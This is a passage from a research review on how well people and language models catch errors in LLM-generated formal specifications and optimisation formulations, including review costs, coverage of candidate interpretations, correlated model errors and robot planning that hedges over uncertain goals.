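When an automatic check raises an alarm, someone has to decide whether it is justified, and a formulation that passes can still be wrong. People could review every formulation instead, but the value of this depends on how many faults they catch, how many faithful formulations they reject and how long they take. No published experiment appears to measure these for optimisation formulations. The closest evidence comes from people reviewing other kinds of formal specification.

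### Judging rules for a robot

Robotics researchers often say that people can check what a robot will do by reading its rules in formal logic. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that made such claims, none of which had tested them on anyone except their own authors. So they tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

The participants judged rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which never move. Each case showed the starting positions and a set of rules in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic that can include numbers and time limits. Participants chose one of three answers:

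- The rules are valid, because every plan that obeys them wins.
- The rules are invalid, because no plan can obey them.
- The rules are invalid, because a plan can obey them and still lose.

After instruction and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. They earned $5 for finishing and 67 cents per correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the best score.

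Participants got an average of 13.6 cases right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score about 33 per cent. But half the rules were valid, so someone who approved everything without reading it would average 50 per cent.

The participants leaned towards approval. They judged valid rules correctly more often than not, but were wrong in most cases where the rules allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, although the question was about every plan. The scoring also counted rejecting faulty rules for the wrong reason as an error, so scores might have been higher if participants had only had to approve or reject.

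Participants' confidence barely predicted their accuracy. They were only about a tenth of a standard deviation more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. A company therefore could not rely on its reviewers' confidence to decide which approvals need a second look.

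Changing the presentation did not help much either. Some cases showed the raw formula, some indented English and some a decision tree. People preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, so unfamiliar symbols were not the whole problem.

In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance with active learning, a standard teaching method. Average accuracy was 65 per cent, higher than in the first experiment. But people did about equally well without active learning, with it, and with it plus feedback, so the method does not explain the improvement.

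### How far the game resembles a production plan

In both settings, a reviewer has to consider what the rules allow as well as what their author intended. If a plant's formulation allows both the intended plan and a bad one that scores higher, the optimiser will choose the bad one. Approving the formulation because it allows a sensible plan is the same mistake that Siu and colleagues suspect their participants made.

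The figure of 45 per cent is a poor estimate of how well managers or modellers would review a formulation. The participants had only just learned the game, while a manager usually knows the plant well. A formulation also has an objective, so the reviewer can look at the one plan the solver returns instead of imagining every plan the rules allow. But a formulation may contain hundreds of numbers from a spreadsheet, any of which could be wrong.

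The bias towards approval is more likely to carry over. Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed another group's data on linear temporal logic from students and researchers who already knew it. They also cite earlier work that found such biases among people checking specifications in Z, a language for describing software.

### When reviewers disagree

Comparing a text with its formal translation is closer to what a reviewer of formulations does. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) studies translations of 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean can check that a statement is well formed, but not whether it matches the textbook. A solver has the same limitation with a formulation.

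Three people independently reviewed translations that a language model had rejected. On 69 of these, any two reviewers agreed on between 69.6 and 74.6 per cent of the verdicts. That sounds fairly high, but the majority judged 57 of the 69 translations unfaithful, and two people who reject most things will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each reviewer rejects. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two reviewers each rejected 80 per cent of the translations at random, they would agree on 68 per cent of them (0.8² + 0.2²). Actual agreement of 74.6 per cent would then give a kappa of (0.746 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.21. The kappas in the study ranged from 0.12 to 0.27.

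These were unusually hard cases, and kappa tends to be low when one verdict is much more common than the other. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 75.9 to 91.1 per cent of a random sample of another system's translations.

Disagreement limits how accurate reviewers can be. When one approves a translation and another rejects it, one of them must be wrong, assuming that there is a right answer. Even if they are correct whenever they agree,

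average accuracy ≤ (1 + pₒ) / 2.

This gives a ceiling of 85 to 87 per cent for the 69 hard cases. The true figure is probably lower, because people can agree on a wrong answer. Lean showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. One omitted the condition a ≤ b, without which the statement is false.

Some errors depend on conventions that a reviewer may not know. According to one textbook statement, a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the translated conditions but does not contain the identity. The three reviewers gave this translation scores of 10, 5 and 2.

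Other disagreements are about the standard for accepting a translation. Two reviewers rejected a translation because it did not explicitly state a property that Lean supplies automatically, while the third accepted it. A company could settle such cases with a written rule. It could also use two reviewers, who may notice different errors, but a third person would then have to resolve their disagreements, which would affect more than one formulation in four at the rates seen in the hard cases.

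### Language models as screeners

People would spend less time on review if a language model read every specification and they read only the ones it flagged. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 405 business questions, such as how many customers would leave if complaints fell by half. Three language models each turned every question into a specification with named fields for the objective, the constraints and the data to include, and 52 per cent of the 1,215 specifications were correct.

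The researchers then asked language models whether a specification contained any error, and compared the answers with the majority view of three people. The models matched the majority 64 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.218. Approving every specification would have matched it 56 per cent of the time. The models also flagged errors too often, in 64 per cent of specifications compared with 44 per cent for the people.

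These percentages imply a detection rate of about 82 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 50 per cent. Both rates are rough estimates, because the same percentages imply a kappa of 0.30, which does not match the published figure.

The models were worse at identifying what was wrong. They reported particular types of error 3 to 23 times as often as people did. Once a person had named the error, a model could often fix it. These repairs reduced the number of wrong specifications from 578 to 238 and raised the share of correct ones to 80 per cent, although some introduced new faults. The people in this experiment were trained coders who could see the intended answers. Gathani and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether ordinary users can read and correct the specifications.

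Newer models do better. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 review the 69 hard translations with access to Lean, then had GPT-6.1 Sol check its work. The combined review found 47 of the 57 translations that the human majority considered unfaithful. It also flagged 4 of the 12 that the majority considered faithful, and Lean confirmed that two of those four were wrong. Where two human reviewers agreed, the models matched them 84 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 to 84 per cent for the third human, so on these cases the models were at least as useful as another human reviewer.

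Running a model is also much cheaper than paying a person. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), GPT-5.2 checked each of 92 Lean problems for six types of error. This cost $6.86 in total, or about 7 cents per problem. The model found 91 per cent of the known errors, but only 24 per cent of its flags were correct, so a person would have to read about four flags to find one real error. It was best at spotting wrong definitions and missing content, and worst at spotting mistakes in the original problems.

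A second model can remove some false alarms. On one benchmark, Ammanamanchi and colleagues used one to filter warnings from a rule-based checker, which cut them from 427 to 277 without losing any confirmed fault. Testing four models as filters on a smaller set of 55 warnings cost between 9 and 42 cents per model.

False alarms become a bigger problem as translators improve. If e is the share of translations that are wrong, d the screener's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate, then

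share of alarms that are correct = ed / [ed + (1 − e)f].

Suppose a reviewer flags 90 per cent of wrong translations and 10 per cent of correct ones. If 30 per cent of all translations are wrong, 79 per cent of the flagged ones will be wrong, but that share falls to 8 per cent if only 1 per cent of all translations are wrong. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when GPT-5.2 judged translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations, but the later review found real translation errors in only four of them.

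Someone has to check those alarms. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of software developers, 89 per cent reported checking whether AI comments on the code they review are valid. Li and Hai warn that false alarms about formulations can lead to repairs that break a correct model.

### What review costs

There also seem to be no published figures for how long an expert takes to review an optimisation formulation. Li and colleagues write that formulation, validation and implementation take substantial time and money, but they give no figures. Software companies have better records because their systems log each proposed code change and each review.

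*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out to double its output with AI. The number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review on average.

| Share of proposed changes (per cent) | Before | After |
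|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 68 |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19 | 84 |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 21 |

AI-written changes also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to final acceptance. This figure is elapsed time, so it does not measure how long anyone spent reading.

The lighter review did no obvious harm, since the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. But He and colleagues point out that many defects never lead to a reversal. An unfaithful formulation could be especially hard to notice later because it keeps producing plans that look reasonable.

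*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations on GitHub. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for much of it.

Without measured times for formulations, the cost of review can only be estimated from assumptions. If a review takes t minutes at an hourly wage of w, then

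cost per caught error = (t/60 × w) / (e × d),

where e is the share of formulations that are wrong and d is the reviewer's detection rate. At 30 minutes and 90 dollars an hour, each review costs 45 dollars. The last column of the table assumes that a language model reads everything first for 7 cents each, with the rough rates from Gathani and colleagues, and that a person reviews only what it flags. It also assumes that the person is equally good at catching the errors that remain. Costs are in dollars, rounded to the nearest ten.

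| Share of formulations that are wrong | Reviewer catches 80 per cent | Reviewer catches 40 per cent | Model screens, then reviewer catches 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 280 | 560 | 190 |
| 5 per cent | 1,130 | 2,250 | 710 |
| 1 per cent | 5,630 | 11,250 | 3,460 |

The review time needed to catch an error depends mostly on the error rate. If the rate falls from 20 to 1 per cent, catching each error takes 20 times as much review time, because the reviewer spends nearly all of it on formulations that were already right. Screening reduces the time per caught error by roughly a third, but screening and review together catch only 66 per cent of errors instead of 80.

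These figures exclude the cost of the reviewer's false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 20 per cent of faithful formulations, and resolving each mistaken rejection costs another 45 dollars, the first figure in the table rises from about 280 to 330 dollars.

Whether a review is worth its cost depends on how long the plan will be in use. At the gearbox plant, the formulation with the wrong profits loses 180 dollars per shift. If one formulation in five contains an error like that, and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of them, the savings cover the cost of the reviews within two shifts. If the plant will use a plan only once, the review costs more than it saves. At an error rate of 1 per cent, each caught error would have to prevent about 31 shifts' worth of losses to cover the cost of the reviews. Review therefore compares best with hedging when the plant will reuse a formulation many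 times.

A company could also skip reviewing the formulations that look safest. Abdul Rahman and colleagues suggest their automatic check could reduce manual inspection in this way. Their GPT-4o results imply that skipping every answer that passed the check in full would reduce the number of reviews by a quarter and leave 9 of the 118 wrong answers unread.

### Looking at plans instead of formulas

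Supporters of human review can object that reading formulas is the wrong task for reviewers. According to Li and Hai, an operations researcher checks a junior colleague's model by asking how the answer should change when the data change, without deriving the model again. A manager who cannot read a constraint may still be able to tell that a plan is absurd.

Looking at a plan is better for finding missing limits than for finding wrong numbers, unless the reviewer also sees what happens when the numbers change. In the gearbox plant example, if the formulation omits the inspection limit, anyone who knows the benches will object to the plan for ten brackets. But the plant can still carry out a plan based on the wrong profits, and a busy manager might well approve it.

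The existing evidence for this idea is only indirect. In the linear temporal logic data that Siu and colleagues reanalysed, people judged whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. They did better than participants in the capture-the-flag experiment, who had to think about every possible plan. But they also had training in the language and only two answers to choose from, so the concrete examples may not explain the difference.

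Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, compared test cases with careful reading. They ran specifications for computer programs on examples with known results, sorted them into five categories, and had people classify 150 of them by hand. The two methods agreed with a kappa between 0.51 and 0.57, depending on which model wrote the specifications. This may slightly overstate the agreement, because the researchers used the same human labels to set the tests' thresholds. The tests could not classify 42 per cent of GPT-5.5's well-formed specifications, which tended to be more complex. In a sample of 50, people left only two unclassified, so reading was still useful where the tests could not classify a specification.

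Experience may matter more than a short course. Siu and colleagues cite research on the specification language Z in which years of practice predicted accuracy better than the type of training. They suggest that practice in auditing, where the job is to find violations, might prepare people better than practice in writing rules. Nobody seems to have tested this with optimisation models.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) lets users specify behaviour without working with formulas. They label examples of behaviour as acceptable or not and answer questions in ordinary language, and the system infers the formula. The paper leaves a study with human users to future work.

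Siu and colleagues also propose asking people which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a particular one is. This might counter the bias towards approval, since a reviewer who has to choose cannot approve everything. But like multiple-choice questions to users, it fails if every option is wrong.

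## Whether a set of candidate interpretations contains the right one

A hedged plan protects the user only if the candidate set, the list of interpretations the system plans over, includes the one the user meant. *Coverage* is how often the set includes that interpretation. It depends on where the candidates come from and whether they tend to be wrong about the same requests.

### Where the candidates come from

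The easiest method is to send the same request to one model many times. A language model picks each word at random from a weighted list of options, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely ones. Abdul Rahman and colleagues sample up to ten programs this way, and Straitouri and colleagues sample fifty. Pellegrino and Mauro found that models formulate the same problem differently when its story changes, so rewording the request between attempts can add variety. However, rewording may also change the request's meaning.

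A system can also use different models. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) describes Agora-Opt, which gives each request to two teams of agents, one built on GPT-4o and the other on DeepSeek-V3. One request asked for the cheapest mix of two brands of paint without saying whether the customer could buy part of a can. The DeepSeek-V3 team allowed fractions and reported a cost of $68.06, while the GPT-4o team required whole cans and reported $78.00. The teams swapped positions in the first round of a debate and settled on whole cans in the third.

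The two first drafts already formed a candidate set containing both readings. A hedging system could have skipped the debate and bought whole cans, because that plan works under both readings and wastes at most $9.94. The fractional plan is useless if the shop sells only whole cans.

### Why counting drafts does not give a probability

Suppose seven of ten drafts assume that the gearbox plant's order can wait. That 0.7 is how often the model wrote this assumption. Hedging requires the share of managers who mean this when they use that sentence. Sampling drafts does not make the two shares equal, so 0.7 may not be the probability that the manager can wait.

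Temperature shows the problem. If the reading turns on one word, which the model picks with probability q at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T it picks that word with probability

q^(1/T) / [q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T)].

For q = 0.7, this is 0.60 at a temperature of 2, 0.84 at 0.5 and 0.94 at 0.3, although the managers have not changed. In the earlier example with plans a, b and h, hedging stopped being the better choice above about 0.92. An engineer who lowered the temperature to get tidier code could therefore accidentally switch the system from hedging to committing.

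How often a model gives an answer can be a poor guide to whether that answer is right, even when a question has one correct answer. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled two small models 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Among the questions where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5 per cent of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and only 28.6 per cent for Llama-3-8B.

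The model's confidence in its own output did not identify the right answer either. When a Qwen sample gave a minority answer, the model typically assigned the letter it chose hundreds of millions of times the probability of the next option. Within a question, the model appeared equally confident in right and wrong samples. Larger models may be better calibrated, but even perfect calibration on science questions would be little help in determining what managers mean by an ambiguous order.

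### Errors that models share

Adding a second model helps only if the two models get different requests wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice questions by measuring how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer.

| Set of results | Models | Same wrong answer (per cent) | Expected from random choice (per cent) |
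|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60 | 33 |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42 | 13 |

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures. The random baseline assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, so some of the agreement may come from wrong options that would also mislead people. The cause hardly matters for a candidate set, because a misreading that models share will fill the set whether or not people would make the same mistake.

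Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic. If two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

probability that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

One study had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and compared pairs from the same family with pairs from different families. With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

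The formula gives a possible reason. Suppose each of two models misreads a request 10 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would miss the intended reading in 1 per cent of cases. With a correlation of 0.36, both miss it in 4.2 per cent of cases, and with 0.26, in 3.3 per cent. Keeping the models in the same family, with a correlation of 0.36, but cutting each one's error rate to 7.5 per cent lowers the figure to 3.1 per cent. Better translation can therefore improve a hedging system's candidate set as much as a more varied choice of models.

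Choosing the models for their variety has a modest effect. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the structure of 38 models' replies to open-ended prompts, then picked groups of five whose replies differed most. On ten benchmarks, these groups gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. How often all five models are wrong matters more for hedging, and that fell by only 0.39 questions per 100. Tieman and Markou found little diversity to use among models from 20 providers.

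Agreement between models is still some evidence that they are right. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), models judged how real events had turned out. Their errors were correlated at 0.53 to 0.69, and a weighted vote was right 83.4 per cent of the time, one percentage point more than the best single model. But when the models were unanimous and highly confident, as they were on nearly half the questions, they were right 97.9 per cent of the time. Unanimity about the plant's order would be weaker evidence, because the models could all choose the same reading without it being the one this manager intended.

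If all the candidate interpretations share a misreading, hedging fails because every candidate is wrong. A checking model with the same misreading will approve them all, so a system that both hedges and checks can have much less protection than one would expect from two safeguards.

### One right candidate or a right majority

Voting succeeds only if the right answer is the most common one. Hedging requires the right answer to be in the set and to have enough influence on the plan, which can happen much more often.

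In Bahuguna's results, voting over 64 samples raised Qwen's overall accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent, but it did worse than a single random sample on 56.6 per cent of the questions. On those questions, the right answer must have been among the samples but lost the vote. Together, these figures imply that the samples included the right answer on about 93 per cent of the questions, far more often than voting selected it.

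The same gap appears across models. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of them, but a majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The vote still beat the average model, which scored about 75 per cent, so a user who did not know which model was best would have gained from it. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore too strong.

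Both gaps overstate the benefit of hedging because each question had only four options. If fifteen models guessed at random, at least one would pick the right answer 98.7 per cent of the time, and a candidate set containing all four options would always include the right answer but would have no value. A formulation can be wrong in countless ways, so a lucky guess is much less likely.

Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verified Answers*, provide figures for optimisation formulations. They drew 64 drafts per problem from two small models, Qwen3-4B and StepORLM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for operations research. If c of n drafts are right, the chance that a random set of k contains at least one right draft is

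1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k drafts from n. The table gives percentages for the models before any further training.

| Model and benchmark | One draft is right | Most common of 64 is right | At least one of 4 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, OptMATH | 14.2 | 24.7 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, Mamo-Complex | 25.0 | 35.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, IndustryOR | 41.6 | 52.0 | 55.1 |
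| StepORLM, OptMATH | 11.0 | 17.5 | 22.3 |
| StepORLM, Mamo-Complex | 52.2 | 62.6 | 72.9 |
| StepORLM, IndustryOR | 36.5 | 46.0 | 49.3 |

In every row, a set of four drafts contained a right answer 3 to 10 points more often than a vote among 64 drafts found one. That favours keeping several candidates. But on OptMATH, more than two thirds of the sets of four had no right draft, so a hedge over them would usually have combined wrong formulations. Zhu and colleagues counted a draft as right if its total matched the reference answer, so mistakes in the benchmarks and lucky matches affect these figures.

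Voting also becomes more accurate with more drafts. *StarOR* (2026) reports that on OptMATH, the answer with the most support was right 12.5 per cent of the time with 2 drafts and 24.9 per cent with 32, though using 32 drafts took about 16 times as much generated text.

Training can raise single-draft accuracy without raising coverage. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for agreeing with its own majority, single-draft accuracy on OptMATH rose from 14.2 to 19.0 per cent, but the coverage of four drafts stayed at 31.3. On Mamo-Complex, single-draft accuracy rose from 25.0 to 27.6 per cent while coverage fell from 44.3 to 41.5. But the same training raised StepORLM's coverage on OptMATH by 8 points. Still, a developer who reports only single-draft accuracy could reduce coverage without noticing.

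With frontier models on ordinary requests, the right reading should appear more often than in these tests, but it may still be rare. Suppose 58 of 64 drafts take reading A and six take reading B, and the user meant B. A vote would choose plan a, which scores −100. If the shares of drafts serve as rough probabilities, A has a probability of 0.91, just below the break-even point of 0.92, so the hedging system chooses h and scores 70. If only five drafts took reading B, maximising expected value would also lead to plan a, but minimax regret would still choose h because it ignores the counts. The system has to keep all the readings it samples, because four drafts taken at random from the 64 would include B only a third of the time.

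### Losing a right answer by choosing

Many systems generate several candidates and then reduce them to one through discussion. In the experiments in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging in multi-agent systems* (2026), at least one model's first answer was right 13 to 14 percentage points more often than the final answer was. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports a larger gap for teams of Ministral-3-8B, a small model, on hard arithmetic problems. At least one agent found the right answer in 53.0 per cent of cases, but the team gave it in only 20.7 per cent.

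Agora-Opt had more success on a set of difficult optimisation problems. Of every 100 problems, its two teams were both right on 36, both wrong on 34, and split on 30, with exactly one team right. In the 30 split cases, one language model judge picked the right formulation 16 times and another picked it 23 times. Debate ended with the right answer in 26 of them, and also in 8 of the 34 cases where both teams had started out wrong. So debate can add the right candidate when it is missing, which neither a judge nor a hedge over the first drafts can do.

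By the same figures, at least one of the two drafts was right on 66 per cent of the problems, only a few points more than the better team alone. (The split implies that this team was right on 60 per cent, while the paper's table gives 63.) Hedging would avoid the choice between drafts in the 30 split cases, but the plan would have to allow for a wrong formulation. Allowing for both readings had little downside in the paint example. At the gearbox plant, if a wrong draft reversed the inspection limit, a plan that satisfied both drafts would have to use the benches for exactly eight hours, for no good reason.

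*Best-of-Majority* (2025) studies how to submit k answers so that at least one is right, and proves that majority voting can fall short by an amount that does not shrink towards zero. A rule that works well for picking one answer may therefore work poorly for building a candidate set.

### The portfolio method

Straitouri and colleagues propose a rule for deciding which drafts to keep. A language model, the generator, writes drafts and assigns each a probability. A second model, or the same one in another role, ranks the drafts by how well they fit the request and is called the evaluator. The rule adds drafts to the portfolio from the top of the ranking until their total generation probability reaches 1 − α, where the user sets α.

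Suppose the plant's order produces four readings, which the evaluator ranks as follows.

| Reading, in the evaluator's order | Generation probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The plant can sell at most four housings | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The order can wait | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The order must leave today | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| The plant must make exactly four | 0.05 | 1.00 |

With α = 0.2, the total must reach 0.8, so the portfolio keeps three readings. With α = 0.4, it keeps two and drops the urgent one.

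The guarantees compare a portfolio of k drafts with the k drafts that people would rank highest. The overlap is the share of those top k drafts that the portfolio contains.

- If the evaluator ranks all formulations exactly as people would, the overlap is 100 per cent, whatever the generator does.
- If the generator never gives a worse formulation a higher probability than a better one, and α is below one half, the overlap is greater than (1 − 2α)/k, whatever the evaluator does.

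The first guarantee holds because the portfolio is then the top of the people's own list. For the second, the drafts left out of the portfolio have a total probability of at most α, so any favourites among them do too. The less favoured drafts that took their places are equal in number and no more probable, so their total is also at most α. Since the whole portfolio has a total probability of at least 1 − α, the favourites in it have a total of at least 1 − 2α. This is more than zero, so the portfolio contains at least one favourite.

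The second guarantee never ensures more than one favourite. With five drafts and α = 0.1, the overlap must exceed 16 per cent, so a single favourite out of five is enough, even if it is the one that people rank fifth.

More usefully for hedging, and without either assumption, the rule includes every draft with a generation probability above α in the portfolio, because the excluded drafts have a total probability of at most α. It also always includes the evaluator's first choice. The portfolio therefore contains the intended reading if the generator writes it with probability above α or the evaluator ranks it first, but the evaluator can only rank readings that the generator has written.

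Both assumptions about human preferences are demanding. On more than half of the science questions, Bahuguna's small models gave some wrong answer more often than the right one, which violates the generator's condition. If one model is both generator and evaluator, a single misreading could violate both assumptions, and then neither guarantee applies. In simulations with up to 100 candidates, Straitouri and colleagues found that the method tolerated a generator that only roughly followed human preferences, even with the worst evaluator, but worse evaluators led to larger portfolios.

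They also tried the method on 25 problems from NLP4LP. GPT-5.4 nano wrote 50 drafts for each problem and scored them. The larger GPT-5.4, which could see the reference solution, then judged portfolios of two, four, six and eight drafts by the score of their worst member. The portfolios consistently beat random selections of the same size.

No people took part in this test, and the judge came from the same company as the model it judged. Kim and colleagues found that judges tend to overrate less accurate models, especially those from their own company, although access to the reference solution should reduce that bias. The score of the worst candidate in a set also matters more to someone who might pick badly than to a hedging system. Eight sound drafts of the same interpretation would score well on this measure even if none of them matched what the user meant. This could easily happen because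 the method assigns probabilities to texts, so two drafts with the same meaning but different wording count as separate candidates.

A person still makes the final choice. This is better than hedging if the manager knows that the order is urgent and can recognise the formulation that reflects this. A manager who cannot read the formulations may discard the right one, as can happen with a vote.

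## Trials of plans that hedge over goals

Unlike the portfolio method of Straitouri and colleagues, which leaves the choice to a person, a hedging system computes one plan from all its candidates. Few researchers have tested such plans, and most of the trials come from robotics, where a machine has to work out what a person wants. How much a trial reveals about hedging depends on

- whether the true goal was among the candidates
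- whether the rival plan came from a well-checked formulation or a naive one
- what hedging cost when the first interpretation was right.

### A stated objective as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagined a robot that crosses a grid. Its objective gives each route a score w·φ, where φ counts the squares of each type on the route and w lists their weights. The robot's designer, Alice, chooses weights that work well on a map of dirt and grass, but she forgets about lava. The robot then has to cross a map that also contains lava.

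A literal robot optimises Alice's weights, including whatever weight lava happens to have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat her weights, w̃, as evidence about the weights w that she really wants. They assume that designers tend to write objectives that produce good behaviour on the map they have in mind:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the probability of w before seeing Alice's objective, φ̃ is the average φ of the routes that her weights produce on her own map, and β measures how good a designer she is. Z(w) is the sum of the exponential term over every objective she could have written, so giving all routes a high score does not make w more probable.

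Suppose one candidate penalises lava heavily, another rewards it slightly, and they agree about everything else. No route on Alice's map crosses lava, so the exponential and Z(w) are the same for both. Her objective therefore doesn't change their relative probabilities, although it gives information about dirt and grass.

The robot then draws a sample of objectives from this distribution and plans for the worst of them. In the version that worked best, it takes the lowest score for each square separately, so it avoids lava if even one sampled objective penalises it. The method also needs a zero point. If every sampled objective gives standing still a score of zero, the robot will not move unless some route scores above zero under all of them. Setting the zero at the average of what the robot met on Alice's map worked best, and encourages the robot to look for familiar ground.

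On test maps with 5 per cent lava, the cautious robot touched lava less often than the literal one, even when it had no lava sensor and used 50 raw readings per square instead. Both robots did worse when Alice's objective relied on a classifier that could only label a square as dirt, grass or target.

The method was compared with a naive rival. In the simpler tests, the researchers drew the rival's objective at random, and nobody checked how that objective treated unfamiliar terrain. Some of the candidate objectives penalised lava, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method needs a reasonable approximation to the true objective among its candidates. The test counted only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score, and the test did not measure how much caution reduced the robot's performance. The researchers acknowledge that their robot would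 also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

Later work adapted this idea. Ratner and colleagues kept the inference rule but planned with the average objective, which removes the caution. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, considered two conflicting learned objectives. Multiplying the evidence from both can give false confidence if either source is unreliable, so their method falls back on a broader range of objectives. In a toy environment, every method they compared involved a tradeoff between being cautious and using the information.

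### Following an ambiguous instruction

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a system called CLIPS in a puzzle game. A person wants one of four gems, which are often behind locked doors. They make some moves and give one instruction, such as asking for a red key when there are three.

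For each gem, CLIPS works out how two sensible partners would reach it. A language model estimates how likely each joint plan is to lead to the person's words. Together with the person's moves, this gives each goal i a probability pᵢ. CLIPS then picks the action a with the lowest expected cost,

Σ pᵢQᵢ(a),

where Qᵢ(a) is the expected cost of reaching goal i after taking that action. In one puzzle, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. One of them leads to both the blue and the green gem, so CLIPS opens that one.

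The trial used 30 game problems and 25 problems in a simulated household, such as setting a table. The table gives the length of the whole plan and the cost of the person's own actions, relative to CLIPS.

| Assistant | Game, plan length | Game, person's cost | Household, plan length | Household, person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CLIPS without the person's moves | 1.26 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.35 |
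| CLIPS without the instruction | 1.68 | 1.46 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| Literal instruction follower | 1.54 to 1.55 | 1.52 to 1.58 | 1.48 | 1.54 |

The two reduced versions of CLIPS use the same expected-cost rule as the full version, so their longer plans come entirely from having less evidence. In the game, the version that ignored the instruction produced plans no shorter than those from taking the instruction literally. Hedging is of limited use when the probabilities come from poor evidence.

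The literal follower was a weak baseline because, in the reported results, it picked a reading at random in proportion to its probability rather than choosing the most likely one. No baseline used all the evidence and then committed to the most likely goal, so the trial cannot separate the effect of hedging from that of better inference. The true goal was always on a list that CLIPS could search in full. The published averages also do not show how much hedging hurt performance on the problems where the obvious reading was correct.

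Later systems dropped the fixed list. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), a language model adds and removes candidate goals during a conversation. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues built a cooking robot that scores each action by how well it fits all the recipes the robot considers plausible. They ran 967 simulated sessions with 30 recipes. Without asking questions, the robot identified the recipe correctly at 57.5 per cent of steps and made 4.9 mistakes per session. The dialogue method, which acts on the single most likely goal, was correct at 56.7 per cent of steps but made 13.4 mistakes per session.

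Hedging may explain part of that difference, since equally good guesses led to far fewer wrong actions. But the cooking robot also planned several steps ahead and watched what the person did, and the dialogue method did neither. With a small language model and questions allowed, a complete list of recipes cut mistakes from 4.1 to 1.6 per session.

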